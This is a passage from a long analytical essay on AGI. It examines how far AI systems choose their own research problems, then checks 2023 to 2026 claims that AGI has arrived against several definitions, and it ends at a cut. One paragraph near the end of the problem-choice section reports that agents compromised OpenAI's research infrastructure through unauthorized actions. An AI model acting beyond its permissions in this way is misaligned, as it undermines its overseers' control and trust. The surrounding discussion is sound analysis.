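Even a test like this couldn't cover everything. Roitblat argues that general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in unexpected ways, which no benchmark with known answers can test. A partial remedy is to stop simplifying tasks for the system. In a Bongard test, the system would then get the twelve drawings and have to say what separates the two groups, with no list of possible answers and no training set built for the purpose. It would have to choose for itself which features of the drawings to describe.

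## How much of their own problem-setting AI systems do

Even in a well-designed test, the tester chooses the problems. Self-directed problem solving is the only major definition of AGI that disqualifies a system for needing people to do this, so it matters how much of the choosing AI systems do in practical use. Most of the evidence comes from research on AI itself, and it shows that leading systems are good at dividing a goal into steps but inconsistent at framing vague problems. There is little evidence that they choose problems well, and none of these studies shows a system with goals of its own.

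### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. A system could meet that definition without choosing a problem. In the same post, the company says "people still set our research priorities". Its staff also choose which findings to follow up and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or deploying systems.

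Researchers nevertheless hand over a large amount of work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

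That is what we would expect if people choose the problems, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who decides. A research director can end a six-month project and abandon thousands of pages of code with one sentence. Similarly, an AI system could make all the important decisions and still produce mostly code.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' tasks had turned out. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. This rate counts only steering after the agent started, not the work of deciding what to ask for, and a researcher had requested every task in the sample. An uninterrupted run would count as needing no intervention even if its instructions had taken a week to work out.

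Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale and the August results. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the fullest description of the scale's top level.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
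|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

The 26% share was below 1% in February. (The shares for the lower levels follow from Anthropic's statement that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.) Even where Claude leads, the work starts with somebody's prompt. That prompt might be "find out why training keeps stalling", which leaves much of the framing to Claude, or two pages of detailed instructions.

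The absence of any AL5 work is also hard to interpret, because AL5 requires both identifying a problem and having permission to deploy the solution. If Claude spotted an important fault that nobody had noticed, fixed it and then waited for an engineer's approval, the work would not count as AL5. A company could keep every project at AL4 by requiring that approval.

Both companies are reporting on their own products. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The companies' statements about what their systems can't do are easier to believe than the impressive percentages, since a company selling AI gains little from admitting that people still choose the problems.

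METR, the group that measures time horizons, has since provided a partial outside check by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He added that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

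### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, describes how the company's employees take on different kinds of tasks as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button. Later she might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, which means framing the problem herself. The most senior people decide what their team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out its own method when someone gives it a goal, but "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals.

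One of its examples is a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude did some of the framing, because nobody told it where to look, but it was already obvious that there was a problem.

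Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of such open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded.

Claude does best when people also supply a way to measure progress. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without failing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

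Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the unsolved research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model's own performance set the bottom of the scale, and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers set the top. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, shared their findings with one another, and closed 97%.

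The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, far longer than the researchers did. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could test a new idea by running an experiment and checking whether the score rose. Writing those rules was a large part of framing the problem, because it turned a vague worry about supervising powerful AI into a number to increase.

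### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems without such a number. The problems were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings online. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has shifted.

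The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, powerful processors for experiments and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both reviewers thought that the papers were poorly written and that the agents had chosen their data badly, relying mainly on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples.

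The agents handled the engineering with almost no technical help, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the original authors had started with.

The agents did badly when those ideas failed. The one studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had 110 hours left but never changed course again.

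The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

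So the agents could frame a question well enough to begin, and could plan and carry out research, but they couldn't reframe the question when the first attempt failed. They were like the solver who keeps rearranging dominoes on the mutilated checkerboard and never thinks of counting colors. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

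A second run of the detection question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, went wrong in much the same ways. Sol improved on the first run by finding a real dataset that had shifted, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had got nowhere, which may have pushed them toward publishing weak negative results. No human outsider attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AGI is not a milestone, are on the core team, and the paper acknowledges that some team members' known doubts about runaway AI progress could have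 influenced the study.

Those are good reasons not to treat the scores of 1 and 2 as precise, but they don't explain why the agents stopped exploring as early as their logs show. The contrast with Anthropic's agents suggests that agents' success depends heavily on people providing a score. It can't establish this, since the two studies used different problems and different standards of success.

### Signs of framing in a newer model

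GPT-6 Astra came out after these experiments, but one demonstration of it bears on framing. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on why people still won't call so strong a model AGI, describes how OpenAI gave two models the same job, building a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into.

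Astra recognized that the client's new career was the most important missing fact, and asked about it. A person had to supply the answer, but that shouldn't count against Astra, because nobody could have worked it out from the request. A stronger objection is that OpenAI chose the example. Huxiu points out that nearly all the favorable examples came from people with early access to Astra or ties to OpenAI, and that the company had edited its demonstration clips.

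The other observation comes from ARC Prize's replays of unfamiliar games, in which Astra wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for positions and plans. Roitblat lists the representation of a problem among the things people have to supply, and here Astra supplied some of it. It's less clear that the shorthand changed how Astra understood a game, the way counting colors on the checkerboard changed which facts about the board mattered. It may only have shortened Astra's notes, like a chess player's abbreviations for her moves. According to Huxiu, Astra also discarded its notation after each game, so it couldn't build on it in the next.

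### Roitblat's prediction and open problems in mathematics

In 2025, Roitblat predicted that generative models could repeat insights from their training data but would not be able to solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer". Mathematics can test this prediction. He gives backpropagation as an example of an insight. Researchers already knew that neural networks with many layers could solve harder problems than single-layer ones, but they had no practical way to train them until several people thought of adjusting each part according to its share of the error.

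An open mathematical problem meets half of Roitblat's condition, because nobody has published an answer. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten such problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems called this a serious misreading, since the model had found solutions already in print. OpenAI deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, but it is what Roitblat said models could do.

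OpenAI made a stronger claim on August 1, 2026. Huxiu reports that the company said an internal model had solved ten open problems, one open since 1999. This time it published 249 pages of manuscripts and formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

A formal proof rules out hidden gaps in the argument, but specialists still have to check that the statement the computer verified matches the question mathematicians were asking, and that nobody had already proved it in an obscure paper. If the ten results hold up, a model has produced answers that no person had found, and the plainest reading of Roitblat's prediction is false for the systems of 2026. He was writing about the models of early 2025, but his reason, that a model can't switch to a new approach unless its designers built that approach in, would apply to later models too.

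The other half of his condition is that the problem must require insight, and a formal check can't establish that. Trying every arrangement of dominoes and counting colors both prove that dominoes can't cover the mutilated checkerboard, and either proof would pass a formal check. Some open problems may similarly need only a known method and more patience than anyone has had. To find out, mathematicians would have to read the ten proofs and judge whether any of them depends on a new way of looking at its problem. They would also need to know how many problems the model attempted and whether anyone suggested an approach to it.

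Mathematics also suits machines because a proof checker provides a definite test for a solution, which ill-structured problems often lack. A system can propose thousands of arguments and keep only those that pass. If this process produces a new representation, the insight is real even though the search was mechanical, roughly as Herbert Simon would have expected. But a system that needs a proof checker to recognize a good idea would have less guidance in a field without one. The agents in Kirgis's study had only critical reviews, and used them poorly.

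Solving a whole list of open problems, even brilliantly, doesn't show that an AI system can pose one that mathematicians would want to add. Someone had already decided that each problem was worth asking about and stated it precisely. Whoever invented the checkerboard puzzle had to see that removing two opposite corners makes an interesting question, while removing two squares at random usually makes a dull one.

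### Choosing the problem

Anthropic has come closest to measuring judgment about what to do next. In real sessions where its researchers used Claude to investigate problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, it found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

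Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, because it deliberately picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that newer models have improved than that they match researchers. The models were also only choosing the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to start.

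A business is a better place to see whether AI systems choose their own problems, because its manager has a broad purpose but no set list of problems. Huxiu mentions a small San Francisco shop that an AI system ran by itself and that lost $62,000 in its first four months. Huxiu blames the system's poor judgment, saying it fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

The loss alone is weak evidence, since many shops with human managers lose money at first, but the rent and the leave are more revealing. A manager who knows the rent is overdue has to treat it as more urgent than the window display, and before approving time off she has to notice that it would leave nobody at the till. These are ordinary examples of choosing which problem to work on to serve a purpose someone else set. But this is a brief secondhand report about one shop, with too little detail to distinguish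 bad priorities from a lack of cash.

Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if people still choose the directions and Claude does nearly everything else. Ideas that change a whole field arrive years apart, it says, and most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the speed of research. A system that makes a hundred researchers as productive as a thousand may matter more to the world than one that picks its own problems, and could still fail a definition of AGI that requires it to pick them.

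The closest thing to evidence that AI systems have goals of their own is their misbehavior. OpenAI says that in July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Unauthorized actions don't establish that an agent has separate goals, because it may be recklessly pursuing the goal it was given, like a courier who runs red lights to deliver a customer's parcel on time. Evidence of separate goals would be an agent that kept pursuing the same thing from one task to the next, even when it helped with none of them.

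### An experiment on problem choice

To measure problem choice, testers would have to vary who picks the problem and keep everything else the same. They could do it like this:

1. Thirty research groups, in fields from crop disease to bridge maintenance, each state their purpose in one sentence. They hand over their unpublished data and notes but remove any plans for future projects.
2. The AI system reads one group's files and proposes four problems to work on, explaining why each is worth the effort. An experienced researcher from outside the group does the same with the same files.
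3. For comparison, the testers pick four more problems at random from the suggestions for further work in recent papers in that field.
4. An editor rewrites all twelve proposals in one format, so that nobody can tell where each came from.
5. Researchers with equal budgets spend three months on each problem. Judges who don't know its source then decide whether the result was worth having.

The random suggestions serve as a baseline, because a system that has read the whole field could repeat suggestions like these. If its problems turn out no better than the random ones, it hasn't shown judgment in choosing them. The fifth step separates choosing a problem from solving it, because people of similar ability would work on each problem regardless of who proposed it.

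Thirty groups would give 120 problems from each source. If 30% of the outsider's problems and 15% of the system's proved worthwhile, that sample would be just about enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment would take 360 three-month projects, or 90 years of work if each needed one person. Agents could do some of the engineering, since Kirgis and colleagues found they could manage it.

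Two smaller tests would cost much less. In one, the testers would give a system the same hospital records with two different purposes, such as shortening waiting times and keeping nurses from leaving. A system that proposed the same problems for both would be ignoring the purpose. In the other, they would hide a serious fault in the files, such as a thermometer that reads two degrees high from March onward. A careful researcher would want to deal with the fault first, and the testers could see within minutes whether the system did too.

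The judges in the full experiment would sometimes disagree about whether a result was worth having, even if they agreed about what it showed. They should therefore score each project separately, and the testers should publish how often they agreed. If one judge values a cheaper pesticide and another values knowing how the disease spreads, a high average score may mean only that the system happened to share the taste of most of the panel.

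## Claims that AGI has arrived, checked against each definition

Nobody has run an experiment like that, and most people who have announced AGI since 2023 have paid little attention to who chooses the problems. Some pointed to the range of tasks a system could do, and others to expert-level results. The two most famous announcements, both from September 2026, included no definition.

### The claims of 2023

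In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI and could be seen as an early, incomplete version of it. They used a description of intelligence that 52 psychologists had signed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. This description defines intelligence by mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues later did more precisely, but it has no scoring rule. Bubeck's team showed that GPT-4 could do a wide variety of things. They also acknowledged that it planned poorly and couldn't keep learning after its training, so they could justify claiming little more than "sparks" under the definition they had chosen.

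Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in an October 2023 essay, arguing that the leading chatbots were already AGI despite their flaws, because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks, including some that nobody had trained them for. They expected people to look back on these chatbots as the first AGI, just as we now regard ENIAC, a 1945 machine, as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and hard to program.

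The comparison works if later systems only do the same thing better, as later computers did, but it works less well if chatbots lack something that more speed and data won't provide. Lasting memory may be an example, since chatbots in 2023 forgot each conversation when it ended.

### The *Nature* comment

The most fully argued claim that AGI has arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

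They don't propose a single decisive test. According to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do when we judge people:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
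- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say leading language models have reached the first two levels. They don't require a machine to reach the third, because hardly any person does.

This definition is based on results, so Chollet's objection to inferring general intelligence from skill applies to it. GPT-5, which came out six months before the comment, scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system can therefore reach the expert level, which most adults would not reach, and still lack an ability that nearly all adults have.

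*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The first phrase can mean simply that a system isn't confined to one kind of problem, which almost everyone would grant about a modern chatbot. "AGI" has come to suggest much more, including a machine that could take over most people's jobs, and none of the three levels tests for that.

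### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, 2026, did not declare that AGI had arrived. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* called the post "very matter of fact" and contrasted it with competitors' announcements. Brockman used bolder language at a press briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his remarks from a report in *The New Stack*.

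Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered any contract provisions. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having the features of today's phones, and Astra might begin an era too. His own verdict was "proto-AGI". If Brockman was making a historical claim, nobody could check it in 2026. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also appealed to hindsight, but they gave a reason that readers could assess at the time.

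Brockman was less guarded in a remark that AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He offered no survey to support this prediction about public opinion.

Brockman came closest to defining AGI in the same interview. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning. Brockman answered that the important question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself.

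So Brockman's standard is closer to Chollet's than to the one in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Anyone who heard "Welcome to the AGI era" and checked Astra against the charter's definition would have used the wrong one. Brockman also didn't say how well a system has to learn. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

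Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). The rest of Huang's post covered how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used and how many more it would soon switch on.

Huang had made a similar claim in March, that time with a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable.

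Fortune notes that few researchers accept this definition, because building a company might not require the full range of human mental skills. A valuation also depends on what investors expect, so a fashionable app could briefly meet the definition. TechSpot reports that Huang thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company but not Nvidia, and that in August he dismissed AGI as a goal for the industry.

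### The replies

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Gary Marcus had asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's better objection, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

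Marcus had doubts about Astra too. In remarks reproduced in a thread called *On Progress Toward AGI*, he complained that enthusiasts had seen the model early and skeptics hadn't. He expected the excitement to fade, as it had after earlier releases. He also wanted to see Astra attempt the ten tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. One is to write a Pulitzer-caliber book with little or no human involvement. The two agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

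Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If this prediction is right, Astra doesn't meet Shane Legg's definition, which allows no failures at things people can typically do, but Walsh didn't name a task. He added that ARC-AGI-3, the test OpenAI had publicized most, covers only one part of intelligence. He is right about that, and the test's makers agree.

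Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in the same article that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test Astra against. She concluded that Astra hasn't achieved AGI, but her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether it has.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports doubts about OpenAI's figures for Astra. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.9%. OpenAI also lowered the rate at which it said Astra invents facts from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected the company of rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the best score. These changes are too small to affect a verdict on AGI, but they are a good reason to prefer independent results.

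### A claim of superintelligence

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

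The proof is an extraordinary result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as machine-verified, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of formal code to 76,000. But it solves one problem in one field, and a person and a model produced it together. On Morris and colleagues' grid, even a program that outperformed every mathematician would be superhuman but narrow, like a chess program.

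Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there are still no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The lack of self-driving cars doesn't matter under definitions that leave out physical skills, but the 20-hour comparison is about learning, which several definitions include. It slightly overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because they have already spent 17 years learning how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do. Chollet's formula would count that as prior knowledge.

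### GPT-6 Astra against each definition

The table gives verdicts for Astra as OpenAI released it in September. Where nobody has published a suitable result for Astra, the table uses one for the nearest tested model.

| Definition | What it requires | Best evidence | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Competence across a wide range of subjects and tasks | Chatbots had it in 2023 | **Met** | Nothing |
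| Expert-level results (Chen and colleagues) | Olympiad gold, PhD-level problem solving, competent practical reasoning | Chen and colleagues' judgment of earlier models | **Met** | An agreed test of practical reasoning |
| "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult's level at most cognitive tasks | Astra: 72.6% on computer tasks, with no human score | **Undetermined** | A comparison with skilled people on many kinds of task |
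| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better work than people at most valuable tasks | Fable 5: about 16% of freelance projects | **Not met** | Whole jobs finished reliably without help |
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in every ability | GPT-5: 57%. Astra still invents facts | **Not met** | Lasting memory and dependable recall |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (ARC Prize) | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness | **Undetermined** | Other kinds of task, and a check on practice with similar games |
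| Self-directed problem solving (Roitblat) | Noticing, choosing and framing problems | GPT-5.6 Sol failed to rethink a research question | **Not met** | Evidence of good problem choice |

Astra and GPT-4 get the same result under the breadth definition, so it doesn't reflect any change since 2023. Chen and colleagues' standard is more demanding, but models had met its clearest parts, such as olympiad gold, before Astra came out. "Competent practical reasoning" is vague enough that a stricter reader could mark that row undecided.

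The freelance results suggest that Astra is probably below the median skilled adult at many tasks, but they cover only a small part of the mental tasks people do. Astra's other results don't show how it compares with people on the rest. Live Science reports that it ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, an independent test of work tasks from 44 occupations, but that ranking compares models with one another, not with an experienced accountant.

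The case against AGI having arrived is stronger under OpenAI's charter because the charter requires more. Astra would have to finish more than three times as many freelance projects as Fable 5 to complete half of them, and nobody has reported such a result. People also stepped in during more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed for its researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

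One clear shortfall is enough to rule a system out under the ten-abilities definition, so a total score isn't needed. Live Science reports that Astra invents facts at a rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests and 51% on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The tests differ, but the second result is far from a perfect score for recall.

Of the definitions that AI has not yet met, Astra has come closest to meeting ARC Prize's. But that definition covers any skill a person can learn, and the evidence comes from one family of puzzles.

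The negative verdict on self-directed problem solving is the least certain of the three, because it depends on an older model and a very small study. The November results in mathematics don't change it because, according to VentureBeat, human researchers "still set the agenda" and supply the initial strategies.

Evidence from other models can also understate or overstate what Astra can do. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the argument and Astra only helped formalize and check it, so the discovery isn't evidence of Astra's abilities. By late November OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, for which the verdicts might differ.

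### Aguilera Briones's framework

Aguilera Briones designed a procedure for this kind of comparison. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth, or could a claimant choose favorable tasks?
3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify what the system has to match, such as the median adult?
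5. Will the threshold mean the same thing next year?

He then records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rules. He refuses to add up the ratings because a total would hide the disagreements he wants people to see.

No definition rated high on all five questions. The definition based on task performance did worst, with one partial rating and four low ones, mostly because someone claiming AGI can pick the tasks after seeing what the system is good at. The definitions based on mental abilities and on learning efficiency did best, with three high ratings each. These ratings measure how well a definition would work as a public standard, not whether it describes intelligence correctly.

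The claim he tested, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, held only under the performance definition. He assembled it from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, and no particular person had made it. He thinks it persuades people because it combines an easy test with an impressive comparison. A system can beat an educated adult at many separate tasks without having everything an educated adult has.

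The verdicts on Astra mostly follow the same pattern, since both definitions it meets are about results on tasks, but three differ from Aguilera Briones's. He reported that the systems of the time were below Competent on Morris and colleagues' levels, whereas Astra can't be placed on that scale until somebody compares it with skilled people on more kinds of task. He left the economic definition open because he had no evidence that AI was replacing labor, but the freelance and autonomy results are enough to show that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition. He also found that systems failed on learning efficiency, citing a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition, whereas Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 leave that question open.

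So new evidence can change the verdict under a given definition. But his main point still holds, because evidence doesn't determine which definition to use.

His exercise is limited because he did all the scoring himself, on sources from 2024 and 2025. He got the same mismatch when he grouped the definitions another way, but he concedes that regrouping them himself doesn't replace an independent check. He wants other people to repeat the scoring.

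### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, and the history of AI gives them some support. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it.

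For decades people treated passing the Turing test as a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. In 2025 researchers had people chat for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human. Most picked GPT-4.5 as the human, but few researchers concluded that AGI had arrived.

But abandoning a test is different from changing the standard behind it. A driving examiner who learns that applicants have memorized the route should change the route, which doesn't raise the standard for passing. She would raise it if she started requiring applicants to park on ice because too many had passed. Doubts about the Turing test also long predate GPT-4.5. Ned Block published his objection in 1981.

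An example of something AI can't do is different from a standard for AGI. In early 2026, Todd argued that AI wasn't yet AGI and mentioned that leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By July, one had. His standard was the level of skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks, so he can drop the example without changing his standard. But a skeptic whose examples keep becoming outdated within months should become less confident about the remaining ones.

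A fair test of the accusation is whether someone wrote down a standard before seeing the result and kept to it afterward. ARC Prize clearly did, since it said both before and after Astra's result that a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

Marcus made his bet at the end of 2024, before the ten-abilities definition he helped write appeared in October 2025. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reverses that order when it says he helped write the definition and "then shifted" to the harder tasks in his bet. Forrester is right that several of the tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that using two standards of such different difficulty invites confusion. But both standards existed before Astra, and Astra hasn't met either.

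Forrester also deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before declaring that Astra met them. It defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals "across domains" by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But Astra met only the first of Forrester's four stages, which requires a system to work "within a specific domain" under close supervision. That stage requires neither the autonomy nor the breadth in Forrester's definition. Even at this stage, Forrester says Astra barely passes the learning criterion, because it loses what it has learned when the session ends.

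Lowering the bar for AGI can be honest. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig openly argued for a modest standard, and Chen and colleagues argued that people hold machines to requirements they would never apply to one another. Critics can dispute those arguments on their merits. For example, they can object that models had already reached two of Chen and colleagues' levels when the levels were set, so passing them is less impressive than meeting a standard fixed in advance.

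Huang's and Brockman's claims are harder to defend. Huang used a billion-dollar company as his standard in March and named no standard in September. Brockman called the concept fuzzy and then welcomed everyone to the AGI era. Neither gave a fixed standard, so their claims can't be tested. The same is true of a skeptic who says only that AGI is undefined, since no result could prove her wrong.

Todd worries that calling today's systems AGI makes the idea seem harmless. If people hear that AGI is here and their lives go on as before, they may ignore warnings about a system that really can do almost everything a person can. Forrester worries that companies waiting for a perfect machine will fail to prepare for a useful one. Bauschard, who writes about education, thinks schools can prepare without settling the argument over AGI, because a system may make ordinary homework pointless long before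 it meets anyone's definition.

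## How the definition changes forecasts and contracts

Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 may be forecasting different events. Careful forecasters write down what would count as AGI, so readers can work out how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from different beliefs about the speed of progress. Companies have also put AGI into a contract, where the definition determined who would own what.

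### Two questions on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the weaker system and November 8, 2030 for the stronger one. The median is the date by which the users' combined forecast gives the system an even chance of having appeared.

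The weaker question used to have "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. In that version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system must be able to do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

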